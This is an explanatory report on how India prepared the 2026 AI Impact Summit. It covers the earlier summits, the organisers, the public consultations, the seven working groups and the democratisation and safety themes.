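# India's preparations in 2025 for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

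## How did India come to host the summit?

The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South (developing countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). The meetings bring together heads of government, ministers, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and usually end with a non-binding joint statement that governments endorse. No permanent body runs the series, so the host has wide freedom over the agenda and name, both of which have changed every time.

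On 11 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi volunteered India as host while in Paris for a summit he co-chaired with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had a year to prepare, although its most senior official at first expected to have less.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK called the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including India and China, and the European Union agreed that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley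 Park* (2023) sets out the practical results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science, governments and companies would support state-led testing of new models before release, and the UK was launching an AI Safety Institute to do such testing. Development was also discussed, but as a lower priority. Equity came last in the chair's list of eight policy questions for later summits, though the UK and its partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa.

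South Korea and the UK co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21–22 May 2024, where leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as linked goals, as the texts in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) show. Most of the concrete results still concerned safety. Sixteen companies signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of safety institutes, and ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, issued a statement promising to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. India was not among the ten countries whose leaders signed the Seoul Declaration and backed the network. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes as fair the criticism that Seoul's extra themes had diluted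 the focus on risk.

### India's record as a chair

India had a smaller role than some countries in the safety network, but it had plenty of experience running international meetings. In 2023 it held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and that September it hosted the leaders at Bharat Mandapam, the New Delhi convention centre where the AI summit would later meet. Under India's presidency, the G20 endorsed a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI, according to Inc42's *India To Host Next AI Action Summit* (2025).

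The Indian government also used that year to promote its digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems on which public and private services can build, such as the biometric identity scheme Aadhaar. Sinha (2025), in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, described a coordinated campaign with help from industry, the World Bank and others, and complained that coverage at G20 events was more tribute than analysis. Sinha expected the same treatment at an AI summit. The prediction had some basis, as by December 2025 MeitY's secretary was presenting this infrastructure, with AI added on top, as one of India's main offers to other developing countries.

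The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum for joint AI projects between governments and experts, gave India more direct experience. India hosted GPAI's summit in December 2023 and chaired its council in 2024. In July 2024 MeitY ran a two-day Global IndiaAI Summit at Bharat Mandapam, and GPAI delegates met alongside it. GPAI's members agreed there to join with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in a partnership of 44 countries. According to GPAI's report on the event, 2,000 people attended in person and more than 10,000 online, and sixteen start-ups exhibited. In hindsight, the event looks like a smaller version of the 2026 summit, which also included a start-up expo.

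### Paris, from the Indian side

France's AI Action Summit was a week of events that ended with leaders' meetings on 10–11 February 2025. Its themes included AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Much of the attention went to investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. MP-IDSA concluded that France had steered the summit series away from safety, which got only weak recognition in the final text.

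Months before Modi arrived, Abhishek Singh of India's MeitY and the French diplomat Henri Verdier began co-chairing a working group on AI governance that brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier explained in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months to find points of consensus and map what governance the field needed. India also took part in groups on other themes, though Sinha noted that even the Indian press had barely covered this work.

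At the plenary on 11 February, Macron invited Modi, as co-chair, to give the opening address. Modi called for common standards to address risks and build trust, then argued that governance also meant promoting innovation and using it for the global good. According to PMIndia, the prime minister's official website, he asked for access to AI for all, "especially the Global South". He said the capacities most lacking there were computing power, talent, data and money.

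Modi also named deepfakes, disinformation and cybersecurity as risks. He illustrated bias with an example quoted by Inc42, in which an app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand will most likely draw a right-hander, because right-handers dominate the training data. He was more optimistic about jobs, arguing that technology changes the nature of work without abolishing it and that countries should invest in retraining. Sinha found the speech "mundane" but saw its passage on access as a clue to how India would position the next summit. Modi also gave a concluding address, and the offer to host came after the opening speech.

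The summit's main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. Its other aims were to avoid market concentration, support good outcomes for workers, make AI environmentally sustainable and strengthen international cooperation. India endorsed the statement, backed a new foundation for public-interest AI and joined a coalition on sustainable AI.

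Counts of the signatories differ. ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, probably because more joined later.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security, though the government agreed with much of it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that it was hard to see exactly what the government objected to. MP-IDSA suggested that Britain may not have wanted to antagonise the US. The US gave no official explanation, but CSIS noted reports that Washington disliked the text's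 emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

This put India, the next host, in an awkward position. More substance on security might have won back Britain, but the United States had reportedly objected to the inclusive language that India favoured. Relations between India and the US on AI were not hostile, however, and Vice President JD Vance publicly endorsed Modi's view that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

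### From an offer to a name and a date

Modi said in Paris that India would "be happy to host the next AI summit". Odisha Bytes, an Indian news site, reported that Macron's office confirmed the plan the same day. S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its top civil servant, also confirmed it that day, saying the summit would take place in India "later this year", meaning 2025. The event had no name yet. Modi's office referred to it as the next AI summit, and Inc42 assumed it would be another "AI Action Summit".

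The earliest dated use of the new name appears to be from 28 May 2025, when the ministry opened a public logo competition on MyGov, the government's citizen participation site (*Logo Design Contest for the AI Impact Summit*, 2025). The competition offered a prize of 25,000 rupees and drew 599 entries. The summit's website retroactively applied the name to Modi's February announcement.

Officials have given two slightly different explanations of the word "impact". The Embassy of India in São Tomé's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025) carried an official text in October that promised a move "from high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". On 8 December 2025, in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan said that Modi had repeatedly told officials to regard AI with a positive outlook instead of fear, and that the name reflected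 an attempt to "move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" towards human development. This was blunter than anything in the ministry's contest notice of May, which had asked designers to convey "trust through safety and ethics" as one of three core ideas.

The dates of 19–20 February 2026 were probably public by early June 2025. An early version of IndiaAI's summit website displayed them when its newest notice was an invitation to consultations in the week of 2 June. The month was certainly public by 31 July, when the state broadcaster reported, in News On AIR's *India to host AI Impact Summit in Feb 2026* (2025), that the IT minister had announced it to Parliament. Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025), released on 7 October, gives both the two days and the venue. MeitY does not appear to have explained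 publicly why it chose those days, or why "later this year" became the following February.

By 3 December the planned summit had grown from two days to five. Lokmat Times' *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to generate actionable recommendations* (2025) reported the dates as 16–20 February. A few days later, Krishnan told CSIS that the new plan was for a large expo with talks and side events running alongside it. Organisers had set aside 50,000 square metres for exhibitors, and bookings already exceeded that.

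Official announcements still gave different dates for the summit in December 2025. On 17 December, the government's press office gave the older dates of 19–20 February in Press Information Bureau's *Shri Jitin Prasada, Union Minister of State addresses and event* (2025), a release about a joint event with France at the United Nations. On 29 December, the state broadcaster gave a start date of 15 February in News On AIR's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February next year* (2025). The older dates most likely persisted because they still described the leaders' part of the programme. Modi's office scheduled his inauguration of the summit for 19 February, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*. During the summit, the government added a sixth day, 21 February, to ease crowding, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till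 February 21* (2026).

### The organisers

MeitY is responsible for the electronics industry, the main law on digital services, social media regulation and cybersecurity. It also handles AI, through a division for emerging technologies. Krishnan told CSIS that the ministry sees itself mainly as a promoter and facilitator of AI, though it also does some regulation.

Its main instrument is the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (103.72 billion), or about $1.25 billion. The Mission has seven parts: computing capacity, foundation models, datasets, applications, skills, start-up finance and safe AI. Private operators supply the computing capacity at an agreed price, and the Mission subsidises the start-ups, researchers and students who use it. The government decided against paying part of the cost of new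 data centres. By the eve of the summit the scheme had more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), according to Open Magazine's *IndiaAI Mission Takes Centre Stage Ahead of AI Impact Summit*. Krishnan presented this arrangement abroad as a model of frugal AI that other developing countries could copy, and it became part of the summit's message. The Mission also supplied the summit's staff.

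Official descriptions of the organisers do not mention a separate summit secretariat. On the expo's website, IndiaAI said that MeitY was responsible for policy direction and for coordination with other ministries and state governments, while the Mission shaped the core themes. IndiaAI is formally a business division of the Digital India Corporation, a public body under the ministry. The MyGov notice for the logo contest listed two ministry mailboxes for GPAI fellows as the contacts for questions, so some of the people who had worked on India's GPAI role had apparently moved on to the summit.

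Four officials were involved throughout the preparations. Ashwini Vaishnaw was the minister and also held the railways and broadcasting portfolios. Jitin Prasada was his junior minister, and Krishnan ran the ministry. Singh, who had co-chaired the governance group for Paris, was an additional secretary at the ministry and chief executive of IndiaAI. All four had spoken at the opening of the July 2024 event.

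### Timeline, February 2025 to February 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Modi offers in Paris to host the next summit; Macron's office and Krishnan confirm it |
| 28 May 2025 | MeitY opens the logo contest, using the name "AI Impact Summit" |
| Week of 2 June 2025 | MeitY holds online consultations on themes |
| 31 July 2025 | State radio reports that Vaishnaw has told Parliament the summit will be in February 2026 |
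| September 2025 | MeitY launches the logo and the summit's main initiatives |
| 7 October 2025 | A government release gives the dates as 19–20 February, at Bharat Mandapam |
| 3 December 2025 | The government gives the longer programme of 16–20 February |
| 16 December 2025 | India and France hold a joint preview at the United Nations in New York |
| 16–21 February 2026 | The summit meets in New Delhi, with an extra day at the end |

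## How were the themes chosen, and who was consulted?

MeitY had a first draft of the summit's themes before most people could comment. In early June 2025 it was showing industry a list of four "tracks", and by mid-September it had replaced them with seven themes. In between, it ran an open call on MyGov, held online sessions with companies and other organisations, and sent officials to meetings abroad. The ministry says these consultations shaped the themes, which may be true, but it does not appear to have published anything linking a particular change to a particular suggestion.

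### The public call

The public consultation ran from 6 to 30 June 2025. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) asked citizens, students, researchers, start-ups and civil society groups to help shape the summit's "themes, focus areas, and key deliverables". It gave no list of options, but it said the summit would advance "inclusive growth, social development, and a healthier planet", which is very close to the guiding principles of Progress, People and Planet that the government later adopted. Officials therefore probably had a rough version of these principles in mind before anyone replied.

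By the close, the site showed 645 submissions. Many were short requests from citizens. One person wrote in Hindi that schools should teach children about AI. Another wanted courts to use AI to connect related cases. In a second post, the same person asked for road cameras that could explain traffic jams, citing a rickshaw meter that had recorded 34 minutes of waiting. A journalism student proposed sessions on recognising deepfakes. Several people wanted AI to help farmers or reach villages, and one urged the government to present AI as a "digital super-power" for workers instead of a threat to their jobs.

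Organisations also replied. The Future of Privacy Forum, an international non-profit, suggested three themes: technologies that protect privacy, governance within organisations that adopt AI, and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The Dialogue, an Indian policy think tank, attached a longer paper with ideas for the summit and the months before it. A start-up founder described their legal software and asked for a conference track on law.

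The quality of the posts varied a lot. One proposal, for an algorithmic impact assessment tool like Canada's, appears three times. Another entry only repeats a sentence from the government's invitation, and a third, as still displayed on MyGov, ends with a chatbot's offer to customise the text for education, health or jobs. The 645 posts therefore came from fewer than 645 people and contained fewer distinct ideas. MeitY later referred to "over 600 citizen responses", although some came from organisations.

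Some people sent in lists of themes that overlap with the final seven. One list included green AI, ethics and governance, inclusion, and collaboration between government, business and universities. Another writer asked for shared data, training in poorer regions and annual reports on AI's social impact. The overlap is weak evidence of influence because most of these subjects were already common in international discussions of AI, and the Paris statement had covered several of them in February.

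### Stakeholder sessions and meetings abroad

The online sessions began in the week of 2 June, slightly before the public call. MeitY met industry and start-ups on 7 June and held another session on 14 June. A manager at a municipal technology company in Tumakuru, in southern India, missed the second session and sent ideas through MyGov instead. More than 500 organisations took part in the stakeholder consultations, according to a later ministry briefing published in full in The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*. The briefing also mentions brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris.

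The Oslo session is probably the closed-door meeting that the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, organised on 25 June with the UN's digital technology office. It took place alongside the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The centre's *Aspirations for the India AI Impact Summit* (2025) says that Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI took suggestions on themes and on how outsiders should participate. The centre's partners, which included digital rights and research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America, could speak early on to the official running the preparations, while people posting on MyGov could not.

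### From four tracks to seven chakras

MeitY's slides for the 7 June session listed seven objectives and four tracks: democratisation of AI, AI for social impact, safe and trustworthy AI, and AI for the Global South. The public call had opened only the day before, so the MyGov submissions can have had little or no effect on this draft.

By 18 September the ministry had a new structure with Sanskrit names. It called People, Planet and Progress the three "sutras", or guiding principles, and divided the discussions into seven "chakras" (literally wheels), each of which would have a working group. The table compares the chakras with the June tracks. The ministry did not publish its own comparison, so the matches in the last column are an interpretation.

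| Chakra | Main aim | Closest June track |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills, AI literacy and retraining | None |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that reflects local languages and cultures | AI for social impact |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparent, accountable governance that different regions can adopt | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Frugal, energy-efficient AI for places with limited resources | None |
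| Science | Wider participation in AI research, particularly in the Global South | None |
| Democratising AI Resources | Fair access to data, computing power and foundation models | Democratisation of AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Spreading proven uses in health, education and farming | AI for social impact |

The safety theme kept almost the same name but was now one of seven themes rather than one of four. The democratisation theme became more specific, focusing on the inputs needed to build AI. Social impact was split into two themes, one of which also covered economic growth. The Global South no longer had a separate track, but it remained a concern in several of the new themes and in how the whole summit was presented. Skills, efficiency and science became separate themes.

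These changes could have come from several sources. People who wrote to MyGov asked for training and greener AI, but France had also put work and the environment on its agenda, and officials may have wanted themes that matched the IndiaAI Mission's existing programmes. In its briefing, MeitY credits "months of extensive consultations" without saying which suggestions it accepted or rejected.

After the summit, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, civil society groups and academics concerned with technology and human rights, raised the problem in *From Delhi to Geneva*. It asked organisers of future AI governance meetings to publish a repository of written submissions, with summaries explaining how people's input had affected decisions. The same records for the Delhi summit would have made it fairly easy to trace India's themes to their origins.

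MeitY may also have settled the list well before September. IndiaAI's invitation to host pre-summit events names all seven themes and covers events from 11 August onwards. The invitation is undated, and officials could have revised it later. But if the list was in the original version, the ministry finalised it within about six weeks of the MyGov deadline.

### The September launch

MeitY presented the new structure at an event in New Delhi on 18 September 2025. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended with his officials, as did Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, according to Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025).

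The ministry also announced the main public activities:

- **Three global challenges.** AI for ALL was open to everyone, AI by HER was for women and YUVAi was for young people. Entrants had to propose AI solutions to public problems.
- **UDAAN.** This was a pitching event for start-ups from India and abroad, with special attention to smaller Indian cities, women leaders and people with disabilities.
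- **A research symposium.** Over one day, researchers from India, the rest of the Global South and elsewhere would present work on AI's impact.
- **An expo.** The plan was for more than 300 exhibitors from India and over 30 other countries, in at least ten themed pavilions.

By the later briefing, the challenges had drawn more than 15,000 registrations from 135 countries but only around 4,700 submissions.

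Much of the launch was about domestic projects that had little to do with an international summit. *MeitY unveils the logo and key flagship initiatives* describes eight projects to build Indian foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government had chosen them from about 506 proposals. The largest, BharatGen, led by a consortium at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, planned models of up to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The company GenLoop planned much smaller models, with two billion parameters, to cover all 22 of India's officially recognised languages. Other projects aimed to screen for neurological disorders using recordings of brain activity, or to discover new materials.

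The government also opened 30 data and AI laboratories, mostly in smaller cities, to teach basic courses. They were the first of a planned 570. Vaishnaw's remarks were about these laboratories and the Mission's stock of AI chips, which had far exceeded the original target of 10,000.

All of this was already part of the IndiaAI Mission. Announcing it alongside the summit gave the organisers something concrete to present as "impact" five months early. It also made the summit a showcase for India's industrial policy, regardless of what foreign governments or members of the public had asked for in June.

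### How pre-summit events worked

Between August 2025 and the summit, IndiaAI let outside organisations add their own events to the official programme. Its *Call for Proposals* was open to government agencies, universities, international bodies, companies, non-profits and industry associations anywhere in the world. They could propose almost any format, including panels, hackathons and academic seminars, but not fully virtual events.

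Applicants had to show that their event related to the summit's themes and would have diverse participants, and that they had some experience organising events. IndiaAI said it would favour proposals from a wide range of countries and consider each event's likely effect, especially in the Global South. It assessed applications as they came in but did not promise a decision before the event took place.

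Successful hosts could use the summit's logo and gained a place in its global programme. They normally paid for everything themselves. In exceptional cases, IndiaAI would reimburse invoiced costs after the event, up to 200,000 rupees (about $2,300) in India or 500,000 rupees (about $5,700) abroad. A small organisation therefore had to find the money first, with no guarantee of getting it back. This probably favoured established institutions, despite IndiaAI's stated aim of amplifying underrepresented voices.

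Each host had to send IndiaAI a summary report within seven days, with recommendations meant to "directly inform" the summit's deliberations. However, the terms did not set out how the reports would reach the working groups or the people negotiating the final texts, and hosts had no right to a response. IndiaAI also specified that affiliation did not mean it endorsed an event's conclusions.

### How many events took place?

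The official totals look inconsistent, mostly because they come from different dates.

| Date | Events | Of which abroad | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About early November 2025 | "Over 50" and "more than 80", in the same note | Not given | More than 650 |
| Later MeitY briefing | About 300 | 57, in over 25 countries | Not given |
| Final weeks before the summit | More than 480 | 83, in 30 countries | Not given |
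| Shortly before the summit | More than 500 | Not given | More than 1,300 |

The November background note most likely gives two figures because an official updated one total but not the other. MeitY said that about 300 events "have been organized", of which 57 "have been held across 25+ countries". The 57 must be the events outside India, not all those held so far, because the ministry had already counted more than 80 by November. This also fits the later figure of 83 in 30 countries. On both counts, more than four-fifths of the events took place in India.

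The last row comes from an article on the website AI Spectrum India. Its figures imply that roughly two in five proposals had led to an event by then. They do not show how many of the others IndiaAI had turned down, how many the hosts had dropped or how many were still pending.

What counted as an event varied. Prosus, a technology investor, ran roundtables in three cities over three months, and IndiaAI's website lists them as one entry. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank, counted separate sessions at the same forum as separate events. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists 22 events by ORF and its partners, 14 of them abroad. If the official total included all 14, ORF was involved in about a sixth of the international programme. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance ran seven events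 under the "pre-summit" label, but the government accredited only four of them.

### Who took part, and who had influence?

IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*, a page on the summit's website, describes two events with very different purposes as contributions to the summit. On 13 November 2025, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, held a closed roundtable in London, where around 20 people from government, business, universities and philanthropy discussed cooperation between Britain and India on AI governance. A week earlier, the Armed Forces Medical College in Pune had run a coding workshop, broadcast to military hospitals, that taught medical staff to set up and adapt language models securely. The workshop may well have been more useful to those attending than another policy discussion, but it was training,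 and it is hard to see what the organisers could have learned from it about their agenda.

Other affiliated events were already established. The Confederation of Indian Industry's health summit on 11 November was the 22nd in an annual series and focused this time on AI and longevity. It reportedly produced international partnerships, notably with Japan, and signed memoranda. Affiliation linked the AI summit to an established health care audience at almost no cost, but the health summit would presumably have gone ahead anyway.

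MeitY hosted some events. KNN India's *MeitY Hosts Pre-Summit Events For India–AI Impact Summit 2026 At IMC 2025* (2025) reported on its sessions at India Mobile Congress, a telecoms trade fair, on 11 October. There were four panels, including one on AI in telecoms. Kashmir Despatch reported that Krishnan said there that international agencies liked India's approach as a model for the Global South.

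The conference in Gandhinagar on 11 December was one of seven regional meetings that the IndiaAI Mission held with state governments. The programme listed Gujarat's chief minister and speakers from Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM Research, Nvidia, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Mission and Government of Gujarat hosting the Regional Conclave* (2025) said the discussions would "directly inform the agenda and outcomes" of the summit. The seven themes had already been public for almost three months, so the conference could do little to shape the agenda, although it could still have affected the outcomes.

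Events were more likely to influence the summit if the summit's organisers attended. Ajay Sood attended a closed meeting on science and safety in New Delhi that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised with ORF and the think tank Carnegie India. A director of the IndiaAI Mission joined a private discussion on 10 December about how to expand successful uses of AI (Carnegie India, *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025*). ORF expected its findings to contribute to the leaders' declaration, and it was well connected, having partnered on some events with India's foreign ministry, embassy in Paris and UN mission in Geneva.

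The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance make the most specific claim of influence. They were in contact with the government from March 2025, before the public call opened. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, they joined two of the summit's expert groups and helped to shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. They also say their efforts made officials more open to civil society. This is their own account, but almost a year of direct contact and a place in the groups discussing the outcomes could plausibly have given them influence.

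Even so, the two organisations were cautious about what such access usually achieves. "Participation does not always translate into power", wrote Mago and Tewari in *Insights Document*, a summary of findings from their pre-summit meetings. They were writing about AI governance in general, where they thought civil society groups and universities from the Global South were often consulted but had little control over agendas or results. They added that people working in health, farming, education and public services were often missing from discussions about rules. India's pre-summit events did reach some of these people, including the military medical staff in Pune, but mostly as an audience or trainees.

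## What did the seven working groups do?

Each of the summit's seven themes had a working group of governments and international organisations, with an Indian chair and, in most cases, two partner countries as co-chairs. Unlike the pre-summit events, the groups had a clear way to contribute to the summit's final texts, and MeitY wanted their results to inform the leaders' declaration. India knew this method from the G20, where working groups of officials prepare much of what the leaders endorse.

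By February 2026 all seven groups had produced something, and the declaration refers to each group's work. In most cases, however, governments only "take note" of the work, and none promised in the text to fund it.

### Chairs and members

The chairs and partner countries below are those listed by MP-IDSA. The dates come from official pages and event notices.

| Theme | Indian chair | Co-chair countries | Hybrid meeting |
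|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Philippines, Rwanda | Probably January 2026, city unclear |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Secretary, Department for Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities | Switzerland, Nigeria | Probably January 2026, city unclear |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, 11 December 2025 |
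| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, Secretary, Ministry of Power | France | Bengaluru, probably 20 January 2026 |
| Science | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore | Probably January 2026, city unclear |
| Democratising AI Resources | Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya | Probably January 2026, city unclear |
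| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow, 12 January 2026 |

None of the Indian chairs came from MeitY. Four were the most senior civil servants in other ministries or departments, and Ravindran was the only one whose main job was AI research. Seven of the thirteen partner countries were low- or middle-income, and four of those were in Africa. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not co-chair any group.

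France was the resilience group's only partner country. IndiaAI's official page for the group, *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group*, lists only France, as does MP-IDSA. Some other lists included the United Arab Emirates, but the official page already showed the group's January meeting, so if the UAE was ever a partner, it had probably stopped being one by then.

It is hard to tell how many governments took an active part. In December, Mohammed Y Safirulla, a director of the IndiaAI Mission, said that each group brought together experts from "112 countries and international organisations", according to IIT Madras (2025), the engineering institute in Chennai where Ravindran works. In February, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gave a total of over 100 countries across all the groups. Totals this large may well reflect invitations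 or registrations more than regular attendance.

MeitY had promised multistakeholder groups in its June slides, but the invitations went to governments and international organisations. In Singh and Ravindran's podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), Ravindran said that no companies had taken part in his group. Outsiders could attend public sessions held alongside some meetings or send ideas through a comment box on IndiaAI's website, but they could not join the closed sessions where members worked on the results.

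### The timetable

The groups began meeting online in November 2025. Democratising AI Resources started on 6 November and Inclusion for Social Empowerment on 17 November. Notice could be short, with the invitation to the inclusion group's first meeting appearing in the Embassy of India in Lima's *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (2025) on Saturday 15 November, two days beforehand. The invitation included a request for India's missions abroad to forward it to the relevant ministries, which may have received it earlier by other routes.

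Safirulla signed that invitation on behalf of an "India AI Impact Summit Secretariat". The secretariat used IndiaAI email addresses, so it apparently consisted of the Mission's staff.

Only the safety group seems to have held its hybrid meeting before the end of the year. The resilience group had a tentative slot in Bengaluru on 16–20 January, which fits NeGD's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* (2026), a notice from the ministry's e-governance division for a meeting on 20 January. That notice does not name a group, and neither do four similar ones. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Guwahati* (2026) gives a date of 5 January, and matching notices give 10 January for Chennai and 16 January for Hyderabad. NeGD (2026) announced a meeting in Mumbai on 8 January. Four groups have no known hybrid meeting, so each probably held one of these four.

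The growth group used the hybrid format in Lucknow. Elets eGov (2026), whose publisher helped to organise the event, described a public programme followed by a closed session, which was the group's fourth meeting. The public programme had one panel on a shared collection of AI projects and another on a proposed set of awards, with speakers from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and Indian non-profits. In the closed session, members met to finalise "key considerations" for their deliverables, with the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, as moderator. The meeting was partly promotional, since one of its stated aims was to showcase Indian uses of AI.

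Holding these meetings in January left little time to negotiate. A revised declaration was circulating among EU governments by 10 February, three weeks after the Bengaluru meeting, and it already referred to deliverables from every group.

### Democratising AI Resources

This group dealt with the inputs needed to build AI, namely computing power ("compute"), datasets, foundation models and skilled people. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) scheduled 90 minutes for the group's first meeting. The first half hour was set aside for welcome remarks, an introduction to the summit and a presentation on the group's priorities and deliverables. Members would then have 55 minutes for open discussion, followed by five minutes of closing remarks.

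The agenda included a presentation on deliverables, so the organisers probably had at least an outline of the results before the members first met. Members could send written comments on the presentation and the issue note until 13 November, a week after the meeting. A week is short for a ministry that has to consult other departments, but later meetings presumably gave members more chances to comment.

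In the issue note, the Indian government argued for treating AI resources as shared global public goods. It warned that many countries, particularly in the Global South, could fall behind because compute, data, models and talent were so concentrated. It argued that wider access would also help the countries already ahead by making supply chains more resilient, reducing the risks of concentration and opening new markets. More representative data could make models less biased. The note also suggested that spreading compute around the world would make carbon emissions less concentrated in existing clusters, which is different from reducing total emissions.

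The final step was to compare AI with digital public infrastructure. The government thought similar principles of open access could guide the development of AI resources.

The comparison works better for some resources than others. Once someone has released a dataset or a model, other people can copy it at little cost. Compute is different. A chip that is busy training one country's model is not available to another country, and somebody has to buy the chip and pay for the electricity. The issue note did not propose who that should be. It left the problem to the members, in three guiding questions:

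1. How could international cooperation make AI resources more accessible and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What were the practical ways to pool and share AI infrastructure?
3. How could development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies support access to foundation models and infrastructure?

Before the summit, MP-IDSA thought the plans for democratisation were still vague. It wanted India to lead an arrangement in which countries with spare computing capacity would pool it for researchers from the Global South. It also suggested shared datasets on subjects such as disease and crop monitoring, though countries could withhold data for reasons of sovereignty.

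The group's main result was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the declaration, governments describe it as a voluntary, non-binding framework to promote access to foundational resources and support locally relevant innovation. In the passage on this theme, they repeat the issue note's concern with access and affordability but do not call AI resources public goods or give richer countries and technology companies any particular role. They mention pooling only in the passage on science.

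### Safe and Trusted AI

Ravindran told Singh that his co-chairs, Brazil and Japan, agreed with India from the start that regulation should not stifle AI adoption. By his account, the three discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about what the group should deliver.

The group's best-documented meeting was at a conclave at IIT Madras on 10–11 December 2025. The institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) hosted the event. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) gave the meeting's two main subjects as an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South and ways to put principles for responsible AI into practice. CeRAI's programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), said the Commons might hold datasets, benchmarks, testing tools, best practices and governance protocols.

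The conclave's organisers planned to run public panels and closed roundtables at the same time, so anyone in a roundtable would miss the panel held alongside it. In the morning, a panel in the auditorium would discuss the Commons while about 20 people in a separate hall, with others online, discussed governance guidelines. After lunch, the panel and roundtable would swap subjects. Companies were prominent on the provisional panels, which included speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute and Indian research groups.

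On the second day, Peter Mattson gave an online keynote. He founded MLCommons, an industry-backed organisation that maintains shared benchmarks for AI. Ravindran later cited MLCommons as evidence that competing companies can cooperate on testing. He also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had supported the idea of a commons when his group suggested it, so the group heard from companies even though they were not members.

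By February the AI Safety Commons had become the Trusted AI Commons, with much the same purpose. Ravindran said it should address the poor understanding of what AI safety means in the Global South and the lack of data and tools for testing systems before people use them there. Researchers had already developed some benchmarks and testing methods for places with little data or money, but these were scattered, and the Commons would collect them in one repository.

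Ravindran had hoped the Commons would be more than a library, but it did not receive enough money to develop new tools. For now, it will only collect existing work and make it easier to find. He hopes that once people use it, the gaps in the collection will show funders where research is needed. This is a reasonable way to start, but the Commons cannot yet do much about the shortage of suitable tests it was created to address.

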